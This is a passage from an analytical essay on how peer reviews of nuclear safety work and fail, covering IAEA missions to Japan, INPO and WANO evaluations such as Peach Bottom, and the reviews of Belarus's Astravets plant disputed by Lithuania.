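Japan did not act on the advice about inspectors. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, admitted this when another IAEA team visited in 2016, according to Claims Journal's *More Room for Improvement in Japan Nuclear Safety* (2016). Before the accident, Japan also did not apply for a follow-up to the 2007 review.

This is far below the 95% figure for plants. Part of the difference may be that a plant manager can often rewrite a procedure or retrain a crew without asking anyone, while NISA couldn't change the inspection periods by itself because they were set in law.

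On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. An IAEA team went to Japan that May and advised the government to preserve regulatory independence and clear roles "in all circumstances". An earlier IAEA team had also asked for clearer roles in 2007, but it had judged the regulator, NISA, to be independent enough. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) is therefore only half right in claiming that the IAEA had given the same advice in 2007.

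Later investigators disagreed with that judgement. Acton and Hibbs (2012) studied the accident in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. According to the summary of their study in Breaking Energy's *Fukushima Meltdown Didn't Have to Happen* (2012), NISA was not independent of the industry or of the agencies that promoted nuclear power. They also found that Japanese officials resisted outside advice, and that many thought such an accident "simply impossible". The tsunami had disabled equipment that was not protected against flooding.

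An independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, went further and called the problem "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulators had come to serve the operators' interests (Nishida, 2022, *What Nuclear Safety Lessons Have Been Learned Since the Fukushima Disaster?*).

The 2007 team had formed almost the opposite impression, that NISA tended to direct and overrule the operators instead of listening to them. It encouraged the two sides to build more trust. Both descriptions could be true, since a regulator can interfere constantly in small decisions and still give way on expensive ones. But in six days of meetings and a visit to one plant, a team would notice the interference much more easily than the concessions.

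The team also relied heavily on Japan's own self-assessment and on documents that NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission supplied. Collegial capture may also have weakened the review, meaning that reviewers are reluctant to criticise a host because they are its colleagues, depend on it for access, or will be reviewed by it in turn. The 2007 reviewers were senior regulators judging other senior regulators, and their leader was the chief regulator of France, which had hosted the first full review of this type a year earlier. There is no direct evidence that any of them held back, and it is easier now than it was in 2007 to see which weaknesses mattered.

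In January 2012, at the Japanese government's request, an IAEA team reviewed how NISA was reassessing the safety of existing plants. It found the process generally consistent with IAEA standards, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Reports On Japan's Nuclear Power Plant Safety Assessment Process*. The team may well have been right about the process, but by September, about 18 months after the accident, Japan had replaced NISA with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry.

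The new regulator invited a much broader review in January 2016. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) lasted nearly two weeks and covered research reactors, waste, radiation sources and emergency preparedness as well as power plants. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* reports that the reviewers praised Japan for quickly creating an independent regulator with greater powers. But they still found the inspection system too rigid. Philippe Jamet, who had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the 2007 mission, told reporters that "inspectors should be allowed to go where they want".

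This time Japan acted on most of the advice, completing ten of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions by the follow-up in January 2020, according to the Japanese regulator's summary of the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan* (2020). Inspectors had gained the right to make unannounced inspections at any time, Nuclear Engineering International reports, more than 12 years after the first team recommended it. What a report finds can also depend heavily on its scope. The 2016 review had not covered the transport of radioactive material, and when Japan asked the 2020 team to look at it, the team made four new recommendations on that subject.

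### The agency's answer and its reforms

The IAEA can fairly reply that it never offered the 2007 review as a guarantee. The report describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit", and Japan set the scope and failed to act on the advice. This is a good defence of the reviewers, but it also implies that other countries had little basis for treating the report as assurance.

The agency was less open about the review's mistakes in one of its later accounts. *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to the IAEA's study of the accident, mentions the 2007 team's praise for Japan's updated laws but not its verdict on NISA's independence. The annex does help explain why the review changed so little. Japan had reformed its nuclear regulation after a radiation incident on the ship Mutsu, a 1999 accident at Tokaimura that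 killed two workers, and the discovery that TEPCO had falsified safety records. Compared with these events, a polite foreign report put very little pressure on the government.

The agency changed its reviews after Fukushima. In September 2011 its member states endorsed an action plan covering 12 areas of nuclear safety, listed in the IAEA's *Main references*. OSART teams now pay more attention to accident management and safety culture, and states began to request missions more often. The 2022 guidelines added a further follow-up visit for plants that have made too little progress on many of their findings.

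These changes make the reviews better at improving practice, but a mission still begins with an invitation. Reviews of regulators come closest to having a timetable. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), IAEA guidelines call for a follow-up two to four years after the main mission, and Japan's 2020 follow-up came on time. For plants, the agency still relied on persuasion in 2022, when Lydie Evrard, the head of its safety department, encouraged every member state to use the service, especially those that had not hosted a mission in recent years. If every plant were expected to host a mission at fixed intervals, operators could no longer wait until a plant was doing well to invite one, and a rival would have more reason to worry about a plant that missed a scheduled mission.

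## Nuclear operators reviewing one another: INPO and WANO

The companies that run nuclear plants also review one another. Their reviewers have a reason to be strict that an IAEA team lacks, because a serious accident at one company's plant can expose all the others to new rules and public hostility. But the reviewers belong to the same small industry as the people they criticise, and they share nearly all their criticism in private.

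### How the two associations work

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission had told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months against standards stricter than those of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, so it told them what results it expected, let them choose the methods and relied on peer pressure.

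INPO's own evaluators work alongside staff on loan from other plants. The team presents its findings to the host's top executives at an "exit meeting", and INPO places the plant in a category. In the 1980s the lowest category was 5, or "marginal". According to most accounts of INPO, chief executives see one another's ratings at a closed annual meeting.

INPO also sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities jointly sponsor. NEIL covers damage to their plants and part of the cost of replacing lost electricity. An insurer that reads the evaluations can charge more to cover a badly run plant, and the other utilities have reason to want this because they share the losses.

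After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, operators around the world formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which began reviews modelled on INPO's in 1991. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) explains that a review starts when a plant asks for one, and that the plant's manager counts as the customer. The team looks for places where practice falls short of the plant's own standards or the industry's, and discusses them with the staff throughout the visit. The results are always confidential. About half of the world's plants had hosted a WANO review by early 2000.

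In *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on INPO, Rees judged self-regulation surprisingly successful. The core of his explanation, as the title suggests, is that the best-run utility could lose its business because of an accident at the worst-run one, so it can't risk being polite about bad practice elsewhere.

That is a good reason to expect demanding reviewers. But a scandal at one plant also hurts the others, so the same reviewers have a reason to keep bad news inside the industry. They are therefore likely to criticize a plant harshly in private but say little in public, which would help plants improve much more than it would reassure outsiders.

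### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Outsiders can rarely read what INPO told a host in confidence, but they can for the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, sent a 12-page letter with a chronology of INPO's warnings to a board committee of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf, and it later reached the agency's public files.

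| Date | What INPO found or did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Found "clear evidence of declining performance" and told the two top executives | Not stated |
| December 1985 | Returned early and called standards "unacceptably low" | 5 |
| April 1986 | Checked progress; Pate also met the two executives privately about a control rod error | None |
| October 1986 | Returned early again, saw some improvement, but linked many incidents to weak supervision of operators | 4 |
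| September 1987 | Found many of the same problems, six months after the NRC had closed the plant | 5 |

INPO was not lenient. It gave the plant its lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive again because the managers had been so defensive at the January 1986 exit meeting. The NRC was also criticising these managers in its own reports, but neither organisation's criticism fixed the problems in the control room.

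The plant was shut down because of a tip to the regulator. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers found operators asleep, told the company's managers without result, and then told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The company's own investigation later collected allegations that essentially every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. One witness described an occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

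INPO had identified the weak supervision that made the sleeping possible, but nothing in Pate's chronology indicates that its evaluators knew about it. They raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep in front of a visiting team, whereas the engineers who caught them had worked the same shifts for months.

Pate still regarded the use of the engineers as part of the problem. He wrote that the operators resented these outsiders and had probably behaved worse as a result, and he advised the company to cut back on measures that bypassed its ordinary managers. This may well be sound advice for rebuilding a demoralised plant, but the engineers were useful to anyone outside who wanted to know the truth about Peach Bottom.

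INPO pressed the utility's board, but late. Pate first briefed the board committee on 28 August 1987, at the committee's request. This was two years and eight months after the first warning in his chronology and five months after the shutdown. He told the committee that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants "has not changed". In his letter the following January, he complained that the operators had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked for copies to go to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC.

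Pate had an obvious interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning. But he attached documents from the time, and Austin did not dispute the history, writing that senior management accepted full responsibility. On this evidence, Rees was right that peers can be severe. It's less clear that they would have achieved much at Peach Bottom without a regulator that could close the plant.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

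The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is a harder case for INPO. In March 2002 its staff discovered that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. An NRC inspection team concluded that boric acid had been corroding the steel for years. The plant had a programme for finding such leaks but had not carried it out properly, and maintenance staff had missed the signs several times.

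INPO's evaluations of Davis-Besse were confidential, so it's unclear what the owner had heard from its peers. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the lessons of the case, describes the discovery of the corrosion as a surprise to both the NRC and the industry, so INPO's teams had probably not flagged it. If they had, their warning did not lead the owner to repair it.

The inquiry that followed concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the industry, the owner and the NRC for failing to follow up relevant experience from other plants. The summary doesn't single out INPO, but one of INPO's main jobs is to analyse incidents and send reports on them to every utility.

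A frank team can still miss a hole in the metal if it mostly studies how people manage a plant, so this could have happened without anyone going easy on a colleague. The NRC could enter the plant by right, yet it allowed Davis-Besse to postpone the shutdown during which the staff found the damage. It had also missed trouble there before. According to GAO, a special NRC team examined the plant's management controls in the summer of 1984 but did not detect the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled the feedwater system. The NRC then replaced such reviews with inspections that followed a single safety system in depth, from design through installation to testing. INPO's evaluations resembled the reviews that the NRC gave up, although NRC staff thought INPO's were more comprehensive.

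### How colleagues come to hold back

Collegial capture can work in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The most familiar danger is that an engineer reviewing another company's plant may soften a finding in the hope of similar treatment when someone from that company reviews hers. Pate's letters show that INPO still gave a plant its worst rating, but INPO's permanent staff had no plant of their own to be reviewed. The danger is probably greater in WANO-style reviews, where visiting colleagues do most of the judging, and greater still if two companies simply exchange teams.

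Shared careers create a longer-lasting tie. Nuclear engineers have few possible employers, so reviewers may soon find themselves working for the people they reviewed. After the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation and looked for a senior executive to lead it. Somebody who had humiliated the company in a review might have hesitated to apply. No one has measured how often reviewers think this way.

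Fear of losing access is better documented. In December 1987 INPO asked Philadelphia Electric for the files of its investigation into the sleeping operators, and the company refused. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and argued that a safety organisation had "an inherent right to know" the facts. After a long conversation, the company agreed to let one INPO manager read the files at its headquarters. They showed that the misconduct was worse than the company had admitted. But the utility was already in disgrace when Pate called. A reviewer who depends on the goodwill of a confident host has much less leverage, which is also a concern for outsiders who evaluate AI models inside the companies that make them.

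Reviewers may also worry that regulators will use their findings against the host. From August 1990 the NRC required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluation and check that the utility had reported any significant safety problem in it, so a blunt sentence could lead to a regulatory case. The NRC tried to limit this fear by forbidding inspectors to keep the reports or use them as a basis for regulatory action. NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were "very general". That could be a sign of cautious drafting, though INPO's attachments on Peach Bottom were blunt.

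All four pressures act on people who have already seen a fault. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, INPO's teams don't compete for the host's business, so they lack the strongest commercial reason to be lenient.

### Evidence from states that review states

Collegial capture among nuclear operators is very hard to measure because the reports are confidential. Governments, however, review one another in public. Since 2008 the UN Human Rights Council has run the Universal Periodic Review, which covers the human rights record of every UN member. The state under review presents a report on itself, and other states then share 140 minutes to make recommendations. The reviewed state must declare publicly which recommendations it supports. All 193 members have taken part voluntarily.

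Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations. They scored each for severity on a three-point scale, from 1 for praise or a trivial request to 3 for a demand that the state change its behaviour. States accepted 96% of the mildest recommendations but only 56% of the most severe. Terman and Voeten then compared friendly and unfriendly pairs of states, measuring friendship by UN General Assembly votes, military alliances, arms sales and aid.

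States reviewed their friends more gently. When two states' voting records were closer by one standard deviation, the average severity of the reviewer's recommendations fell by 0.13 points. Military allies were also milder, by about 0.04 points, and donors were easier on countries that received much of their aid. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 states that spoke used their time to congratulate it. Japan, one of its donors, called it a model of democracy.

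Friendship influences reviews on average, but friends still often criticize one another. Military allies made 1,454 recommendations in the most severe class.

The study also includes a rough test of the return-visit mechanism. A lottery sets the order of reviews, so some states happen to review others in the same year they are reviewed themselves. If fear of retaliation made reviewers gentle, these states should be the gentlest, but Terman and Voeten found no sign that they were. The test is not conclusive, because every state knows its turn will come within a few years, and those with a later date may be just as careful. But the result counts against the simplest form of the theory, in which reviewers trade leniency when their reviews are close together in time.

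States also responded differently depending on who criticized them. For each standard deviation closer their voting was to the critic's, they were about six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, even when the subject and severity were the same. For the most severe recommendations, the difference was eight points. Acceptance is only a promise, but according to one count, states had at least partly carried out 48% of accepted recommendations by the midpoint between reviews, compared with 19% of the others.

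Terman explains the pattern in UChicago News' *When does shaming work*. Leaders usually criticise a friend only when they care strongly about the issue, so the friend takes the criticism seriously. They condemn rivals whether or not they care about the issue, because doing so gives them an advantage. Terman later found that adversaries also tend to choose the subjects that most threaten the other government's legitimacy.

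A host learns most readily from friends because it is more willing to act on their criticism. But friends praise freely, so their praise gives an outsider little assurance. Praise from a reviewer who would have enjoyed finding a fault would be far better evidence. The reviewers who can best help a host improve are therefore likely to be different people from those who can best reassure an outsider, and a host choosing its own reviewers will usually prefer friends.

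The human rights review is poor evidence of whether reviewers find hidden faults, because the diplomats who take part don't inspect anything. Terman and Voeten note that it rarely reveals new abuses. It shows how willing diplomats are to criticise abuses that all the participants already know about.

### Does secrecy buy candour?

Operators have a serious argument for keeping reviews confidential. INPO officials told GAO that if the public could read the reviews, plant staff would be less open and utilities would cooperate less. They also argued that a publicly criticized utility would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements. INPO measures plants against a standard of excellence, so even a safe plant's report lists many shortcomings, which a newspaper could easily present as dangers.

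Wahlström and colleagues largely agree. They say hosts often make IAEA reports public in some form, which tends to produce "a quite diplomatic report". They think WANO's secrecy allows a more open review and better learning. They warn that if operators used the reviews to convince the public that nuclear power was safe, the main purpose would become blurred and plants might start competing over results. Their paper relies on WANO's own documents and conversations with its staff, so it is better evidence of how insiders understand the trade-off than of how large the effect of secrecy is.

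Secrecy doesn't guarantee candour. At Peach Bottom, everything INPO told the company before the shutdown was confidential, and its managers were defensive anyway. Reviews can also be candid when they are made public. In the 1990s Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, had all its nuclear plants reviewed and published the full text, although the findings were bad enough for it to shut several plants for extended periods. But Ontario Hydro's leaders evidently wanted to hear the worst. Publication might well have silenced the staff of a company whose leaders did not.

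On balance, the argument that secrecy protects candour is convincing for what individual workers tell reviewers, but weaker for the overall rating. A rating of 5 would not identify any worker who had spoken frankly, and INPO could in principle publish the rating while keeping the interviews secret. Utilities would still fear embarrassment, but the risk of embarrassment is part of what would make a good rating valuable to an outsider.

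Secrecy also does harm beyond the reviews. When the NRC learned of a problem that might affect several plants, it normally issued a public notice. In about 12 cases over two years, it dropped the notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately, so the public was not told. In one case, three plants had wrongly adjusted the same type of relief valve, an error that could weaken a plant's ability to shut down safely. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

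### The Critical Mass case

American courts spent years deciding whether the public could read reports that INPO had been sharing with the NRC since 1982. In 1984, the NRC refused to release them to the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information, as Judge Harry Edwards recounts in a 1991 opinion. The group sued. A trial court ruled for the NRC twice, and an appeals panel reversed it each time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1991).

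The full appeals court then ruled for secrecy on 21 August 1992. Until then, judges had asked whether disclosure would make it harder for the government to obtain such information, or would harm the company's competitive position. The court kept that test for information that the government requires. For information that a company provides voluntarily, it created a simpler rule, which the U.S. Department of Justice calls "categorical", that exempts anything the company would not customarily release to the public. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary of the ruling, notes that INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees. In March 1993 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

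The disputed reports concerned incidents at plants. INPO's plant evaluations were even harder to obtain, because NRC inspectors read them on site without taking copies, so the agency ordinarily had none to release.

The 1992 rule helped keep INPO's reports from the public because INPO had chosen to share them with the NRC. If the NRC had compelled INPO to hand over the same reports, the campaigners would have faced the older test, under which they had twice won on appeal.

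### WANO since Fukushima

Wahlström and colleagues expected every operating plant in the world to have hosted a WANO review by 2005. If that happened, Fukushima Daiichi had hosted one before its 2011 accident, and outsiders never learned what the reviewers thought of the plant.

Since the accident, WANO has moved towards reviewing each plant every four years, with a follow-up after two. This gives its members a regular timetable, which OSART missions lack, although outsiders may not notice when a plant misses a review.

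WANO also reviews company headquarters, to see how decisions there affect safety at the plants. Such reviews could matter, since Pate traced Peach Bottom's troubles to the corporate offices. WANO is working out which reviews by other bodies, including INPO and the IAEA, can count as equivalent to its own. That would spare plants some duplication but could restore a little of the host's choice if some accepted reviews were easier than others.

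WANO still describes the purpose of its reviews as helping members improve. The new timetable makes visits more predictable, but outsiders can't learn the results from it.

### Inferring from outside

An outsider who knows only that a plant has hosted its peer reviews on time learns almost nothing about that plant, because the same was true of Peach Bottom in 1986 and is true of most well-run plants. The outsider can't rely on unraveling either. A plant with an excellent evaluation normally stays as quiet as one with a terrible evaluation, so silence is close to neutral in Milgrom's sense.

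An outsider can reasonably think better of the industry as a whole. If regular criticism from competent colleagues gets faults fixed, fewer plants will have serious ones, and an outsider should be less suspicious of each plant to begin with. But the outsider needs separate evidence, such as public records of incidents, to know that faults are being fixed, and will still find it hard to tell the worst plant from the others.

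The timing of visits would reveal more. INPO returned to Peach Bottom earlier than normal because it was worried, and it makes progress checks only at plants in its lower categories. Anyone with a full calendar of INPO's visits could therefore have spotted the trouble by the spring of 1986 without reading any reports. Publishing the calendar would not breach any worker's confidentiality, but it would show which plants had done badly, so utilities would probably resist it for much the same reason that they resist publishing ratings.

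Insurance premiums could be another clue, since NEIL reads the evaluations and loses money if it ignores them. A sharp rise in a plant's premium would be hard to explain away if outsiders could see it. But Philadelphia Electric had authorised INPO to send NEIL its evaluations in November 1984, and Pate's chronology records no action by the insurer before the shutdown. NEIL insures only the utilities' own losses, and GAO found that the insurers covering the industry's liability to other people did not receive INPO's reports.

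## Lithuania and the reviews of Belarus's reactor at Astravets

Belarus's nuclear power plant stands near Astravets (also spelled Ostrovets), close to the Lithuanian border. Belarus has invited several foreign teams to review it, and their verdicts have been mostly favourable. Lithuania, which an accident could badly harm, still wants the plant to stop running.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, built the two reactors with the help of a $10 billion Russian state loan, according to Interfax's *Литва потребовала в Совете ЕС по окружающей среде приостановить работу БелАЭС*. The first reactor joined the grid in November 2020 and the second in May 2023. Lithuania's environment minister says the plant is 40 km from the densely populated region around Vilnius, the capital. In a complaint reported in tv3.lt's *VATESI kreipėsi į Baltarusiją dėl Astravo AE*, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI,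 says about a third of Lithuanians live in the area that Belarus should have studied before choosing the site.

The dispute started with the choice of site. The Espoo Convention requires states to assess a project's cross-border environmental effects and consult the neighbours it could harm. In April 2013 the treaty's compliance committee found that Belarus had approved the site without meeting these requirements. Belarus had not formally consulted Lithuania or explained why it chose Astravets, according to NucNet's *Belarus nuclear plant in non-compliance with Espoo Convention*. The treaty's members endorsed the findings in 2014 and suggested that Belarus ask the IAEA for an independent assessment of the site.

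Belarus then accepted these reviews:

| Review | Who set the scope | What it left out | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA site mission, January 2017 | Belarus chose the topics and agreed the terms with the IAEA | Why Belarus chose this site | The report |
| European stress test, 2017–18 | European regulators, in a standard specification from 2011 | The choice of site, everyday operation | Belarus's own report, questions and answers, the reviewers' report |
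| IAEA operational mission, 2019, with a follow-up in October 2021 | Belarus and the IAEA | The choice of site, the reactor's basic design | A summary of the follow-up |
| European check on the stress test's recommendations, 2020–21 | European regulators | Mostly, anything outside the earlier recommendations | Belarus's action plan, the reviewers' final report |

### The site mission of 2017

The IAEA reviews sites and external hazards through Site and External Events Design (SEED) missions. A state picks from several modules, one of which covers how it selected the site. Belarus asked for a mission in September 2014 but left that module out.

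The IAEA's *Safety of the Belarusian NPP against Site Specific External Hazards* (2017) reports the results of a review by four IAEA staff, including a press officer, and two outside experts, who spent five days in meetings at the energy ministry in Minsk. The programme lists no visit to the plant. The team worked mainly from two chapters of the plant's preliminary safety report, comparing each hazard with what the design could withstand. For example, the worst flood expected in 10,000 years would be 51.5 metres below the site. The worst earthquake expected over the same period would shake the ground at 0.10 g, a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, and the design allows for 0.12 g.

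Nearly every entry in the team's tables ends with the words "no safety issues". The reviewers suggested better documentation of lightning and electromagnetic interference. They also noticed a possible inconsistency between the earthquake calculations and the local soil, and asked Belarus to document the calculations properly in the final safety report.

Lithuania rejected the mission before it ended. In *Linkevičius*, a statement by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Foreign Minister Linas Linkevičius objected that the team would examine only the modules Belarus had selected and that Belarus would then mislead people by publicising the positive findings. He concluded that the plant's developers had something to hide. Lithuania had been asking for a full mission since 2013, and the ministry complained that Belarus had ignored its requests to include Lithuanian experts on the team.

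According to the ministry, the IAEA confirmed in reply to a Lithuanian letter that the host had decided the scope. The IAEA's own account differs slightly. It says the host state chooses its modules, and the team leader then sets the scope in consultation with the host. The plant's operator, Belarusian NPP, said that Belarus and the IAEA had defined the modules together, "in full compliance" with the recommendation of the Espoo members. That is a generous reading, because the recommendation followed a finding about how Belarus had chosen the site.

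Lithuania also exaggerated when its ministry said that Belarus had "skipped the assessment of the site", since the team did review the site's flood, earthquake and weather hazards. But Lithuania was right on the main point, because the team did not examine why Belarus chose Astravets over the other sites it considered. The reviewers listed an IAEA standard on population distribution among their references, but neither their findings nor their comparison of site and design mentions the people living nearby.

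The prediction about publicity also came true. On the mission's last day its leader, Greg Rzentkowski, announced that Belarus had taken "into due account all external hazards" in designing the plant, according to Belarus.by, the government's website. The report became public only months later, when Belarus's energy ministry published it before the IAEA did. Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA didn't assess site selection for Astravyets N-plant in Belarus* reports that the state news agency then told readers Belarus had adequately analysed all aspects of safety in selecting the location, although the reviewers had not assessed the selection.

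### The European stress test

After Fukushima, the European Union tested its nuclear plants against extreme natural events, loss of power and cooling, and severe accidents, and it invited neighbouring countries to do the same. Belarus agreed in June 2011, though it had no obligation to. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) had already settled the technical specification with the European Commission, the EU's executive, so Belarus could not shape the questions to suit its own plant, though it helped approve the practical arrangements.

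Belarus published its self-assessment, and the public had two months to send questions. A team of 17 experts visited in March 2018, with observers from the IAEA, Russia and Iran. Lithuania's regulator was among those that supplied experts, according to Belarus.by's *European conclusions on stress tests of Belarusian nuclear power plant presented*. Belarus had refused Lithuania this kind of involvement a year earlier.

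The EU team gave an "overall positive" verdict but warned that seismic data was not fully available, as Dalton (2018) reports in *Belarusian Nuclear Station Meets 'Stress Test' Standards, EU Peer Review Concludes*. Lithuania Tribune's *EC calls on Belarus to assess Astravyets NPP's seismic safety* adds, citing unnamed sources, that the report criticised Belarus for designing the plant without first carrying out a thorough seismic assessment. The IAEA team had reviewed the same subject 14 months earlier and asked only for better documentation. But in 2021 the European team judged the earthquake assumed in the design to be appropriate, so the IAEA's main conclusion held up.

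The two governments then argued about what the stress test had shown. Belarus's regulator, Gosatomnadzor, maintained that it had revealed no safety deficits. Lithuania's Ministry of Energy called that claim irresponsible in *Commissioning and operation of Unit 1 of the Belarusian NPP* (2021). The dispute was partly about wording. PrimePress' *Lithuania urges to shut down Belarus' NPP* explains "deficiencies" as breaches of Belarusian regulations, and a plant can comply with all of those and still need improvements.

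### Starting the reactor before finishing the work

Belarus sent ENSREG a plan for carrying out the recommendations, and in July 2020 the European reviewers replied with 93 questions. Belarus answered in October and November. It started the first reactor on 3 November, and an incident occurred at the plant within about a week, according to LRT's *Lithuania's nuclear watchdog urges European regulators to act against Belarus NPP*.

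ENSREG blames the pandemic for the postponement of a visit planned for that December, but Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *Lithuania's Foreign Minister Gabrielius Landsbergis* that Gosatomnadzor's officials did not attend the preparatory talks, which forced the team's leader to cancel. Both causes may have contributed. The reviewers reached the site in February 2021, when VATESI said that Belarus had only partly implemented eight of 29 recommendations.

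When commercial operation began in June, the European Commission (2021), like Lithuania, objected to the timing, calling it "regrettable" that Belarus had not first addressed all the recommendations. An outsider could reasonably infer something about Belarus's priorities from its decision to go ahead, whatever the reviewers thought of the design.

The final European report, in November 2021, was much more favorable to Belarus. ENSREG counted 17 of the 22 recommendations as fully implemented and the other five as in progress, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant*. The plant now had a system that shuts the reactor down automatically if the ground shakes at more than 0.06 g. But parts of the fire-extinguishing system in buildings that house safety equipment were not qualified to survive the design earthquake. The reviewers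 did not think a fire there would directly endanger the reactor, because it has a separate passive cooling system, but they encouraged Belarus to upgrade the fire-extinguishing equipment.

A month earlier, an OSART team had returned to follow up on the 2019 mission's findings. World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets* reports that the plant had resolved several of them, including one on its accident management programme, but still had work to do on its management system, fire prevention and chemical handling.

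That December, Belarus's prime minister, Roman Golovchenko, called Lithuania's criticism unjustified and said the IAEA and ENSREG had noted the "fulfillment of all recommendations", according to BelTA's *Lithuania's criticism of Belarusian nuclear power plant dismissed as unjustified* (2021). ENSREG had praised Belarus's openness, but both organisations had just listed unfinished work.

Lithuania responded more warmly to the European report than it had to the site mission. In a note to other EU governments, which appears in the Council of the EU's *The importance of ensuring nuclear safety at the Belarusian NPP* (2021), it commended the reviewers and especially welcomed their statement that all the recommendations were equally important. But it kept demanding a shutdown. In *Safety issues of Belarusian NPP must be solved without delay*, VATESI objected that the first reactor still lacked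 four safety measures and that Belarus's plan omitted some further recommendations about accident management and emergency ventilation. VATESI used the invited reviews as a list of faults, and wanted both reactors suspended until Belarus had resolved every issue from the stress tests and from "other international missions".

### The findings under the Espoo Convention

Lithuania had no such reservations about the Espoo findings. In February 2019 the treaty's members decided that Belarus had not provided enough information to justify its choice of site. A Lithuanian statement called the decision "hard proof" that Belarus had broken international law and said it supported Lithuania's decision to refuse the plant's electricity, according to Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*.

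Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the committee had never explained what information was missing, that the treaty contains no test of what is sufficient, and that Belarus had no proper chance to comment. The environment ministry blamed Lithuania's "politicized position". Belarus had some reason to worry about Lithuanian influence, since Lithuania had won a seat on the committee in 2014, but Lithuania still needed many other states to agree to the decision. In December 2020, at a meeting that Lithuania organised, the members reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply, and they adopted another decision against it in 2023.

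The Espoo findings concern paperwork and consultation. They show that Belarus did not properly justify its choice of site, but they do not show that the site is unsafe. Lithuania has tended to conflate poor justification with poor safety, much as Belarus conflated a site's hazards with the reasons for choosing it.

### The dispute in 2026

Belarus now plans a third reactor at Astravets. According to Interfax, Lithuania's environment minister, Kastytis Žuromskas, told his EU counterparts in March 2026 that the plant's operation and expansion should stop until a thorough, independent assessment had covered all the safety issues and Belarus had met its obligations under the Espoo Convention.

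In September VATESI wrote to Belarus again, saying it was still waiting for answers about the choice of site, the earthquake resistance of some safety equipment, the effect of a large airliner crashing into the plant, and the stress test's recommendations. It also asked for the technical causes of unplanned shutdowns. In an earlier letter, VATESI had made a similar request about abnormal events at the first reactor, according to Pozirk's *Lithuania warns Belarus against operating nuclear plant with unsolved safety issues*.

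In October Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, told the head of the IAEA that his country had serious doubts about safety culture at Astravets and other Rosatom-built plants, according to tv3.lt's *Su TATENA vadovu susitikęs Budrys perspėjo*. The following month Rosatom's chief executive said a deal on the third reactor was extremely close. Belarus hopes to sign it by the end of the year, according to Interfax's *"Росатом" обсуждает с Белоруссией технический облик третьего энергоблока БелАЭС*.

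### Weak evidence or a closed mind?

Lithuania may have stayed unconvinced because the evidence was weak, or because no evidence would have moved it.

Lithuania's reaction to the site mission fits the first explanation well. A rival need not be prejudiced to reject a report before reading it if it knows the host has kept the main question out of scope, because even a clean report won't answer that question. Lithuania had named the review it wanted years earlier, and other governments had endorsed a similar request. Linkevičius went too far only when he inferred that Belarus must be hiding something. By January 2017 both reactors had been under construction for about three years, and an adverse finding on the choice of site would have been very expensive for Belarus. Even a host that believed its site was safe might therefore have avoided asking for a review of that choice.

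Some of Lithuania's remaining questions also come from gaps that the reviewers themselves recorded. The IAEA's tables show that the plant's design protects it against a light aircraft of 5.7 tonnes. Belarus relies on a no-fly zone and diverted air routes to protect it from larger ones. The reviewers accepted this, but a neighbour still has good reason to ask about an airliner.

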